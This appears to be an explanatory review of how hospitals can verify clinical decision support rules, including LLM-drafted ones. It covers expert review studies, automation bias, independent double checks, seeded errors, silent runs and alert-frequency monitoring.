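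The first-round figure of 93% was therefore falsely reassuring. The second-round document, unlike the first, included the exact wording of each recommendation, which may have made the omission easier to see. That is a good reason to show reviewers the alert text as well as the logic. The other authors generally accepted the change once their colleague had suggested it, so they may have missed the problem rather than disagreed about it.

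The team tested the running system separately on real patients' records. A pain nurse, a primary care doctor, a psychiatrist and an opioid researcher compared its advice with what they thought the guideline required. They found many coding errors, including diagnoses with the wrong codes and important data that the system failed to import. The experts who wrote the guideline could not have found these errors from the Rules Document, because it described what the team meant to encode, and the code sometimes did something else.

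### When a useful suggestion is wrong

A rule can match its guideline and still not be worth showing to a doctor. The ATHENA-OT reviewers ran into this problem once most of the rules were accurate. One rule warned about opioids for patients with any personality disorder, and one author wanted to limit it to the antisocial and borderline types. The reviewers also disagreed about whether to show every accurate message or only those important enough to take up a primary care doctor's time. Trafton and colleagues recommend explicitly asking reviewers about importance.

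In an early study of ChatGPT, *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) asked the chatbot how to improve seven alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They mixed its 36 suggestions with 29 that clinicians had made during an earlier review of the same alerts. Four physicians and a pharmacist, all with training in clinical software, then rated the suggestions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) without knowing which came from ChatGPT.

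| Statement | ChatGPT's suggestions | Human suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I understand this suggestion | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| It includes relevant concepts | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| It will be useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| I can accept it without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |

ChatGPT produced nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions, but only two of its 36 scored at least 3 for acceptance without edits. One was to exclude patients receiving palliative care from an alert about unnecessary treatment for a childhood lung infection. The other was to exclude patients with a pending blood-clotting test from an alert about not having had that test. ChatGPT's suggestions were on average more than twice as long as the others, so the experts may sometimes have guessed which were its.

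One of the highest-rated suggestions included a drug that doesn't exist. For an alert against giving live vaccines to people with weakened immune systems, ChatGPT proposed adding "adalimumab, etanerfigut, and golimumab" to the list of drugs that suppress immunity. The experts caught "etanerfigut" and said it may have been an error for etanercept. The suggestion still scored 4.4 for usefulness, because adding that family of drugs was a good idea, but only 2.2 for acceptance without edits, a difference that an overall rating would have hidden.

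Another suggestion for the same alert was to "exclude" patients receiving radiation or chemotherapy, and the experts rated its usefulness at 4.5. They presumably took it to mean that these patients shouldn't receive the vaccine, which is a sensible reading in conversation. But if a model or an analyst turned the sentence directly into code, the rule could do the reverse and suppress the warning for some of the patients who most need it.

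The experts' average ratings were statistically reliable (0.86, where 1 is perfect), but the experts disagreed about some of the medicine. ChatGPT suggested that certain antidepressants increase the risk of nausea after an operation. Two experts found this useful, while another said that antidepressants aren't usually linked to such nausea and may even reduce it. Averaging the scores couldn't show who was right, so someone would have had to check the evidence.

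The version of ChatGPT in this study ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The study is more useful as a warning about rating scales. On a review form for the CT rule, reviewers should first say whether the rule matches NICE's recommendation, answering separately for each phrase. They should then say whether the suggestion would help a GP, and at what point in an appointment. The people who wrote the guideline may be better placed to answer the first question because they know what they meant by "weight loss", while GPs may be better placed to answer the second because they know whether they would welcome another alert.

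Some members of the same research group later looked for evidence of the alerts' usefulness from clinicians who had received them. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise the comments clinicians leave when they dismiss an alert. These comments can show why an accurate alert is unhelpful, but they can't reveal cases where an alert should have fired but didn't.

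### Experts checking patient-selection queries

Researchers often use a computable definition, or "phenotype", to find everyone in a database who has a certain disease. For diabetes, the definition might require a diagnosis code together with a high blood sugar result. This logic is much like the "if" part of a clinical rule, so studies of these definitions offer further evidence about expert review.

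In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 turn published definitions of five conditions into database queries. Each model wrote three queries per condition, one from the full document, one from the text alone and one from the diagrams alone, for a total of 30. Two specialists in this kind of work scored every query from 0 to 4 on seven aspects, including its logic, timing, codes and readiness for local use.

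The researchers had already told the models to check and correct their own work twice, first as an outline and then as code. The specialists still found many errors, some of them serious:

- For autoimmune disease, o3 accepted a single diagnosis or test result, although the definition required repeated diagnoses over time.
- Claude added autoimmune diseases that weren't in the definition and left out many that were.
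- For kidney injury, Claude wrote "at least three times" the patient's usual creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) where the definition said "more than three times".
- For diabetes, o3 merged several separate sets of requirements into one broad list joined by OR.

Medical knowledge would help a reviewer notice some of these errors, such as the wrong diseases. It would help much less with the creatinine limit, because both versions are medically plausible. To find that error, a reviewer has to compare the query with the definition symbol by symbol.

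Queries that the models wrote from diagrams alone scored much worse than the others. Text alone worked almost as well as the full document. A guideline's flowchart may omit exceptions that appear in its text, so a reviewer who compared a rule only with the flowchart could miss the same exceptions as the model.

The two specialists' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.798 for o3's queries and 0.898 for Claude's. This measure counts a two-point difference between scores four times as much as a one-point difference, so the specialists could differ by a point fairly often and still get a high result. As in the NICE study, the researchers didn't seed any errors. They also didn't check patients' charts to see whether the queries had selected the right people.

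*Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms* (Ye, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the queries' results instead of asking experts to read them. Eight AI systems wrote queries for type 2 diabetes, and the study compared the patients each query selected with those selected by an established definition. When the systems received little information about the database, none of their queries ran on real hospital records without changes. When they received a detailed description, all of the queries ran and found more than 90% of the patients they should have found.

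But the queries also selected many patients who didn't fit the established definition. Their F1 scores on the hospital records were between 0.57 and 0.68, which implies that this was true of roughly half the patients they selected. A specialist reading the code might have suspected a problem but could not have estimated its size. The comparison is imperfect because the established definition is also a set of rules and may misclassify some patients.

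The studies differ in what they asked people to judge, so their results can't be combined into a single success rate for expert review.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Standard | Main errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | Three clinicians | Rules in code and controlled natural language | NICE's wording | Omitted details |
| Trafton and colleagues | Three guideline authors | An English description of human-written rules | What the guideline intended | Overly strict advice and a missing safety check |
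| Liu, Wright and colleagues | Five experts in clinical software | Suggested changes to alerts | The experts' own judgement | An invented drug and partly correct advice |
| Yan and colleagues | Two specialists in patient selection | Database queries | Published definitions | Wrong logic, codes and limits |
| Ye and colleagues | No reviewers; a program compared the results | Patients selected by each query | An established definition | Queries that didn't run or selected the wrong patients |

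None of these studies measured how many known errors a clinician who can't program would find. The experts in the last three human reviews in the table had experience with clinical software or data, or had written the guideline themselves. A ward nurse or GP might find the logic harder to follow, but perhaps be better at judging whether an alert would be practical.

### Reviewing the steps before the finished rule

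Other projects have used experts at different stages. Yu and colleagues had experts verify GPT-4o's simplified rules for Chinese hospital quality indicators and the list of clinical facts each rule needed. For *PathWISE*, analysts at NHS England examined the original cancer flowcharts, not the CQL the system generated from them. Its developers plan to test the finished alerts with clinicians.

Reviewers may also need to see what a model has discarded. Liu, Barrett and colleagues, in *Advancing Electronic Clinical Quality Measure (eCQM) Interoperability*, describe a tool that translates CQL quality measures into database queries. During translation, a model removes codes that seem irrelevant. The researchers plan to let people review these removals. Without that step, a reviewer might see a list of valid codes and not know that an important one had been removed.

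*Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)* (2026) recommends that experts check the choice of sources, the extracted criteria and the numerical limits before a model builds anything from them, because a wrong limit is harder to notice later. Gupta and colleagues' method produces a list of terms that a clinician could check at that stage. Checking the list wouldn't catch every omission, because the list for pancreatic cancer included "ultrasound" but the CT rule on the sample review sheet didn't. Their three clinicians judged the finished rules, so the study can't show whether an earlier check would have caught more omissions.

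## Organizing reviewers so that they find errors

A hospital decides how many rules its reviewers read in one sitting, whether they see the model's draft before forming their own view, and whether anyone else reads the same rule. Almost all the evidence on these choices comes from trials of diagnostic advice, inspections of spreadsheets and software, and drug checks on hospital wards, rather than from reviews of clinical rules.

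### Why a competent reviewer approves a faulty rule

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less carefully for evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

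The first 20 rules that a good model drafts might all be correct. If two rules in 100 are faulty, a reviewer could read all afternoon without seeing one. AHRQ, an American government agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. There is more support for the idea that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports this effect and adds that explanations don't reliably help. A clinician who can't read code will find every rule hard to check unless someone provides a faithful translation of the code and a way to run test patients.

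Tired or hurried reviewers also find fewer errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites software inspections in which people found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200. Some inspectors may have read faster because the code had fewer errors, so speed may not explain the whole difference. The usual advice is to limit each session to two hours. At five minutes a rule, the 56 lung cancer rules in Gupta and colleagues' study would take nearly five hours, or three sessions.

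### Trials of wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how researchers in Pakistan tested 44 doctors in summer 2025. Each doctor had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

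Doctors given the altered advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. The altered advice was wrong in only three of the six cases. If the first group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

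*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, it is unclear which one helped.

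A similar light beside each drafted rule could direct reviewers to the doubtful ones. But it would be green whenever the three models made the same mistake, and Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies often do. Reviewers who trusted the light would then read the faulty rule less carefully than they would without it.

Citations can mislead in the same way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported the system's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

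In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

The finding matters for rule review because a drafting tool can easily print the guideline passage beside the rule. The passage may be genuine and relevant without supporting every detail of the rule. For example, a CT rule that said "over 60" could accurately cite NICE's recommendation 1.2.5 even though the recommendation doesn't support that threshold.

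Some of the evidence is encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor correcting such a note can check it against their memory of the consultation, whereas a reviewer of a drafted rule has only the guideline to compare it with.

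These studies all concern advice or notes about individual cases, so their relevance to rule review is an inference. A rule reviewer has some advantages, such as a written source and no patient waiting. But unlike a doctor who follows one wrong suggestion, a reviewer who approves one wrong rule affects every patient to whom it applies.

### Writing one's own version first

One possible defence is for reviewers to write their own version of the logic before they see the model's. This doesn't require code. For the CT rule, a GP could read NICE's recommendation and fill in a blank form:

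- the youngest age included
- what the patient must have
- what else counts, and how many of these are needed
- what the alert should suggest, how soon, and what to do if that isn't available

A colleague or a program then puts the form beside the draft. A reviewer who has just written "60 and over" should be more likely to notice "over 60" in the draft, and one who has written "within two weeks" has a reason to look for "urgent".

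Asking reviewers for their own analysis before they see the AI's is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who gave their own analysis first scored 82% overall and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, which is not a significant difference. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better than those who gave their own first.

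That doesn't settle the question for rule review. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors, so following it was usually a good choice. A trial with wrong advice would better test whether writing first protects people. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every physician answered first, but they still abandoned many right answers when a citation seemed to support the system. A reviewer's form may therefore help only if the reviewer can't quietly change it after seeing the draft. Every difference between the form and the draft should stay on a list until someone resolves it by checking the guideline's text.

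The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the doctor had entered an analysis first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent draft or critique from a model should therefore keep the reviewer's form out of the model's input.

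### What a second reader adds

Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of the faults in a set of rules. A second reviewer who is equally good and misses faults independently will miss 40% of the faults that the first one missed. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the faults and find 84%. In general, *n* independent reviewers who each find a share *p* of the faults will together find a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

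Two reviewers will find fewer errors between them if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 errors are invisible to any clinician who reads the rules, perhaps because they lie in the local codes. A clinician who finds 60 errors has found three quarters of the 80 visible ones. A second clinician finds three quarters of the 20 visible errors that the first missed, which is 15 more, so the pair finds 75.

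| Who reviews the rules | Faults found if misses are independent | Faults found if clinicians can't see 20 of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One clinician | 60 | 60 |
| Two clinicians | 84 | 75 |
| Three clinicians | 94 | 79 |
| Two clinicians, and an analyst who finds 15 of the 20 hidden faults | | 90 |

In this example, a third clinician finds four more faults and an analyst finds 15 more. The numbers are invented, but experiments confirm that people tend to miss the same errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. Students working alone found 63% of them. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%. If their misses had been independent, the groups would have found 95%. In a software experiment that Panko's later review cites, individuals found 23% of the seeded errors and teams of three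 found 44%. Those teams would have found 54% if their misses had been independent.

The students' meetings uncovered no new errors. They only combined what members had found alone, and one group lost an error that a member had found. A coordinator who merged three separate lists might have achieved the same result without a meeting. Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, found something similar with 59 experienced professionals who used seven methods to test a small program. The most effective methods used pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings. A meeting can still be useful for deciding whether a reported fault is real.

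Myers also found very large differences between individuals. Reviewers can't easily tell how good they are at finding errors, since Panko's students were overconfident when they worked alone. Experience with the tool may not help much. In one experiment in Panko's review, experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones, while qualified accountants found slightly more than business students. The accountants' result is mildly encouraging for clinicians, who know the subject but not the code.

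### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals already use pairs of nurses to check high-risk medicines before patients receive them. This double-checking is common, but there is little evidence that it works. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether staff followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm.

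One reason may be that most double checks aren't independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of these, but nurses checked only 36 independently. For 3,296 doses, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose they had calculated. Among the doses that required a double check, double-checking had no significant association with errors. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

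The same could happen with rules. If a GP tells a pharmacist "I've been through this one and it's fine, could you countersign?", the rule will have two signatures but little more than one review. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, also lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses don't follow double-checking procedures. Each of these could affect rule reviewers too.

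Independent double-checking has helped some nurses find more errors in simulations. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses identified more errors than nurses working alone, but still missed many. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a commentary by researchers who study double-checking, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to find planted errors when they worked in pairs than when they checked alone. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, in which people unconsciously make less effort because someone else is doing the same job. In their own simulation, truly independent checks helped experienced nurses but not those with less than five years of clinical experience.

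The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices considers independent double checks a weak safeguard on their own but worthwhile when staff use them selectively and properly. A hospital could reserve two full reviews for clinical rules that might do serious harm, such as a rule that recommends stopping a medicine. To keep the reviews independent, both reviewers should submit their findings before either sees the other's.

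### Telling readers what to look for

A checklist helps if its items are specific. In a simulated chemotherapy clinic, ten nurses used an old checklist and a new one to check infusion pumps that a colleague had programmed. They caught 3 of 20 identity errors with the old checklist and 16 of 20 with the new one, which had an item for comparing the patient's armband with the drug label. The new checklist also added a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but the nurses caught none of the 30 errors in clinical decisions with either checklist.

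"Does this rule make sense?" is therefore unlikely to be a useful question on a review form. A better question is "Which words in the alert and in the guideline specify how soon the scan should happen?", because the reviewer has to find both phrases to answer it. Most of the other items on the form come from the error types in earlier sections: limits, exceptions, time periods, codes, the trigger, and what happens when data are missing.

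A team can assign each reader different faults to look for instead of giving everyone the same list. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this in the 1990s on students who inspected software requirements. Readers with assigned fault types found more faults than readers with a general checklist, who did no better than readers with no guidance. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Still, two people who look for different faults are less likely to overlook the same one.

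For the CT rule, one reader could consider the patients who should get a suggestion and look for anything that would prevent it. Another could look for patients who would wrongly get one, such as a 25-year-old with back pain. A single reader could also do both in separate passes.

### Dividing the work

People in different jobs also notice different things without being told to. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) describes a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors while preparing an opioid. Physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and the choice of syringe.

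Some faults involve two jobs. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe an alert that reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. Pharmacists and physicians share that task, and the alert fired when a physician started before the pharmacist had finished. A reviewer who knew only the pharmacist's part or only the physician's could easily have approved the alert.

In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists proposed the rules, and then the clinical pharmacy team and a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists validated them. The committee included people who understood how laboratory results behave as well as people who knew the drugs. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* drew on interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital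 with pharmacists and nurses from the groups that govern alerts, practising physicians who served as clinical leads, and a member of the information systems staff.

For rules that a language model drafts, the work could be divided among four people:

| Person | Main work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | Fills in the blank form from the guideline, compares it with the draft, and writes the expected answers for test patients | Notices that the CT rule lacks "urgent" |
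| Pharmacist | Checks every drug list, including the forms in which people take each drug; acts as second reader for rules without drugs | Removes ciclosporin eye drops from a list for blood monitoring |
| Analyst | Opens the code lists, searches local records and traces failed tests | Finds that local GPs type weight loss as free text |
| Safety lead, who may also have legal duties | Decides which rules need two reviews, collects findings, and holds back any rule with an unresolved question | Delays the CT rule until a specialist decides how much weight loss counts |

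No study has tested this arrangement. It rests mainly on the earlier calculation, in which adding an analyst who could see hidden faults helped more than adding a third clinician. A small GP practice won't have all four people and would probably have to share them with its neighbours or rely on its software supplier.

Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) give the fullest list of recommended practices in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*. They collected 72 candidate practices from publications, interviews and earlier research, then used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts rates proposals over several rounds until it approaches agreement. In the first round, 28 experts reduced the list to 47 practices in seven categories: knowledge management, design, building, testing, deployment, monitoring, and people and governance. In the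 second round, 25 experts rated the importance and feasibility of each practice.

The 47 practices are based on expert opinion. The panel didn't measure whether hospitals that follow them have fewer malfunctions, and some of the practices may do little. The researchers call the full list an ideal, because few organisations have the staff and money for all of it, and the most robust procedures require a data warehouse (a separate copy of the hospital's records for analysis). A hospital with limited time could start with the practices that the experts rated both important and feasible, then measure whether its reviewers find more faults.

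### Using seeded errors to measure a review team

The 60% in the earlier calculation was an assumption. A hospital can estimate its own figure with seeded errors, which the NICE study lacked. The safety lead puts errors into copies of rules believed to be correct, mixes the copies into an ordinary batch, and counts how many seeded errors the reviewers find.

Results should be separated by type of fault, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In the opioid simulation, participants dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight planted problems, but only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy to the drug, and only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form. They completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

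Even 40 seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 32 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 91%, so a small team would have to combine results from several months. The safety lead should also count how many correct rules the reviewers reject, because someone who objected to every rule would find every seeded error without helping to separate correct rules from incorrect ones.

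The number of seeded errors in a batch matters too. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tested people and models on reports with 127 planted errors. The researchers warn that errors were more common in these reports than in real ones, so the results show performance under test conditions. Rule reviewers who know that half of a batch is faulty will probably read it more carefully than usual. Spreading a few errors over many batches would give a more realistic detection rate, but would take longer.

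Seeding also risks letting a deliberately faulty rule reach patients. The safety lead should keep the altered copies out of the system that releases rules, and a program should compare each rule with its clean version before the rule goes live.

Two independent reviewers' findings can also be used to estimate how many real faults remain. If one reviewer finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is left. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch.

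The estimate is too low when there are faults that neither reviewer can detect. In the earlier example with 100 faults, each clinician finds 60 and 45 appear on both lists, so the estimate is 80. It omits the 20 faults that neither clinician could detect. Seeding a few errors of that kind, such as a wrong code list, would reveal the problem, because both clinicians would miss them.

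## Silent runs and monitoring after release

A review team usually works from the guideline, the rule and a small set of invented patients. A silent run tests the rule on real records without showing its output to clinicians. It can reveal problems that depend on how local staff work, such as the swallowing alert in Dallas missing "as needed" orders.

### Trying a rule on real patients

A hospital can run a rule on past records or on live ones. Using past records is quicker, because a program can go through a year of appointments overnight. But for each appointment, the program must use only what the record contained at the time. If a GP coded a patient's weight loss in June, a rule that used this code for an appointment in March would seem more accurate than it is. A live run avoids this mistake and tests the trigger, but the team has to wait for patients to come in.

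Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes the Brigham, runs new and revised alerts silently for at least two weeks, because the number of alerts varies with the day of the week. The CT rule would need a longer silent run, since one practice might see only a few qualifying patients a month.

After the run, clinicians judge a sample of patients:

1. An analyst selects some patients for whom the rule fired and some for whom it didn't, then mixes them together.
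2. Two clinicians read each chart independently, including the typed notes, without knowing what the rule did. They decide from the guideline whether the patient should have had the suggestion.
3. The analyst compares their answers with the rule's output, and a specialist settles any disagreements.

The team should also decide in advance who will contact the GP if a chart shows that a patient needs a scan now.

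### Why fired alerts can't reveal missed ones

Suppose the CT rule checks 5,000 patients in a silent run, and 100 of them meet NICE's criteria.

| | Should get a suggestion | Should not get one | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule fired | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Rule stayed silent | 40 | 4,880 | 4,920 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

Reviewers who read the charts of all 80 patients with an alert would find that 60 alerts were right and 20 were false. They would find the same whether the rule had missed no patients or 400, because none of the missed patients is among the 80.

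The same table gives several measures, which are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of fired alerts that are false | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| False-positive rate (share of patients who should get no alert but do) | 20 / 4,900 | 0.4% |
| Missed-alert rate (share of patients who should get an alert but don't) | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Accuracy (share of all patients handled correctly) | (60 + 4,880) / 5,000 | 98.8% |

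Accuracy is the least useful of these measures for a rule that applies to few patients, because a rule that never fired would be 98% accurate here.

Reading a few silent charts at random won't help much either. Only 40 of the 4,920 silent patients are missed alerts, so a random sample of 100 has a 44% chance of containing none. Reviewers can work more efficiently by concentrating on near misses, such as patients aged 60 or over with back pain whose notes mention weight loss. If there are 400 near misses and reviewers find nine missed alerts in a random 100 of them, the estimate for the whole group is 400 × 9 / 100 = 36 missed alerts.

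The team should still sample the other 4,520 patients for whom the rule did not fire, because the definition of a near miss may overlook the same cases as the rule. Finding no errors in *n* random charts gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100 charts that is 3%, which would still allow about 135 missed alerts among the 4,520. The team can also check whether the rule would have fired for patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer.

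Partners uses similar arithmetic to decide how many fired alerts to check. If 60 randomly chosen alerts in a row are correct, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of fired alerts are false, but this check doesn't measure how many alerts were missed.

### Three tools written in CQL

Isabelle, Ip and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, chose patients whether or not an alert had fired, so their test could reveal both false alerts and missed ones. They built three tools at an academic medical centre, with the logic written in CQL. Two were for emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, and the third was for women who had had breast cancer. They randomly selected 50 emergency patients and 50 breast imaging patients from 2023 and checked the tools' output against the patients' records.

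| Tool | False alerts, among patients who should get none | Missed alerts, among patients who should get one | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers educational material about blood clots | 1 of 42 (2%) | 0 of 8 | 98% |
| Advises on a CT scan for a suspected clot | 0 of 30 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 96% |
| Advises on breast imaging after cancer | No such patients in the sample | 0 of 50 | 100% |

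The paper's abstract gives the first tool's false-positive figure as 11.1%, which is one false alert out of the nine that fired. The 2% in the table is one out of the 42 patients who should have had no alert.

The third tool's perfect score is the least informative. Everyone in its sample should have had an alert, so a tool that fired for every patient would also have scored 100%. The tool was meant to exclude women with stage 4 cancer, but the researchers already knew that it included them because the hospital's diagnosis lists didn't record stages accurately enough. The sample couldn't test this weakness because no patient in it had a recorded stage of 4.

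The second tool's missed alerts are more worrying, but with only 20 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Isabelle and colleagues also re-entered the patients in a separate test copy of the record system, so they could have missed problems with live data. The results show that CQL rules can work well on real cases, but that a hospital needs a larger and more varied sample before relying on them.

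### What silent runs have caught

Partners has the most experience with silent runs. By 2017 it had silently run 248 new or revised alerts, all of which had already passed formal testing. Staff found a malfunction, or a clear way to make the criteria more accurate, in 92 of them (37%).

One alert reminded doctors to record a hospital patient's main diagnosis. In the silent run, it fired for more than 1,000 patients a day. Chart reviews showed that many of them were in emergency departments or areas around operating theatres, where the reminder made little sense. Restricting the alert to admitted patients cut that number by about 80%. After release, staff reviewed more charts and removed about half of the remaining alerts.

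That second correction came from another routine check, in which Partners monitors each alert for at least two weeks after clinicians start to see it. Staff found problems in 45 of the 248 alerts (18%) this way, almost always because of errors in moving the alert from the test system to the live one. Rules therefore still need monitoring after release, even if they have had a silent run.

### Charts of how often a rule fires

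After release, the number of alerts is the easiest thing to monitor. A control chart, the basic tool of statistical process control, helps staff tell an unusual change from ordinary variation. For a count with an average of *c*, the usual limits are *c* ± 3√*c*. An alert that fires 100 times a week on average would have limits of 70 and 130.

If a new drug code stopped a fifth of those alerts, the count would fall to about 80 and stay inside the limits. Control charts therefore include tests for patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. These tests matter even more for rules that seldom fire. A rule that averages four alerts a week has a lower limit below zero, so it could stop firing completely and its count would still be inside the limits. The CT rule would probably have this problem in a single practice. Combining counts from many practices would give a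 steadier chart, but could hide a failure at one of them.

Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts on the five years of Oregon records in which they had found four malfunctions. Only 154 of the 226 rules had a steady enough history for the method. In those rules, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies that an expert had spotted by eye, a sensitivity of 95%. But they flagged 62 rules in total, so only 29% of the flags matched the expert's choices (the positive predictive value).

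Both percentages measure agreement with one expert's visual judgement, a weaker standard than confirmed malfunctions. Eight of the 21 anomalies the expert identified across all the rules had benign explanations. Nine remained unexplained, and the researchers thought these would have been much easier to explain if staff had noticed them soon after they began. Some were years old, and the record system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules.

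More elaborate statistical models can look for sudden shifts, seasonal patterns or gradual trends. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six models on four alerts with known malfunctions. Five detected the faults in reminders about lead tests and a pneumococcal vaccine. The sixth detected the fault in the amiodarone alert, whose numbers had fallen gradually. This supports using more than one model, but four known faults are too few to show how the models would perform on a hospital's full set of rules.

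Partners runs an automatic detector on all its active alerts. Between November 2016 and September 2017, the detector flagged 128 changes, and staff reviewed 97 of them.

| Result of the review | Flagged changes |
| --- | --- |
| Real change, and the alert needed revision | 5 |
| Real change, but no action needed | 63 |
| False alarm | 24 |
| Still under investigation | 5 |

The detector once raised a false alarm because doctors ordered fewer scans on the Fourth of July. Doing about 19 reviews for each repair may be worthwhile if a review takes a few minutes, but a small hospital would need to plan for the work.

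All these methods detect change. If the CT rule went live without its brackets, it would produce a large and steady number of false alerts, and the chart would show nothing unusual unless someone had estimated the correct number of alerts beforehand.

### What annoyed clinicians write

The comments that clinicians type when they dismiss an alert can reveal rules that have been wrong from the start. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, used such comments to look for faults at Partners. Of 282 rules that fired over almost two years, 120 had at least ten comments. A researcher read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second researcher reviewed the conclusions.

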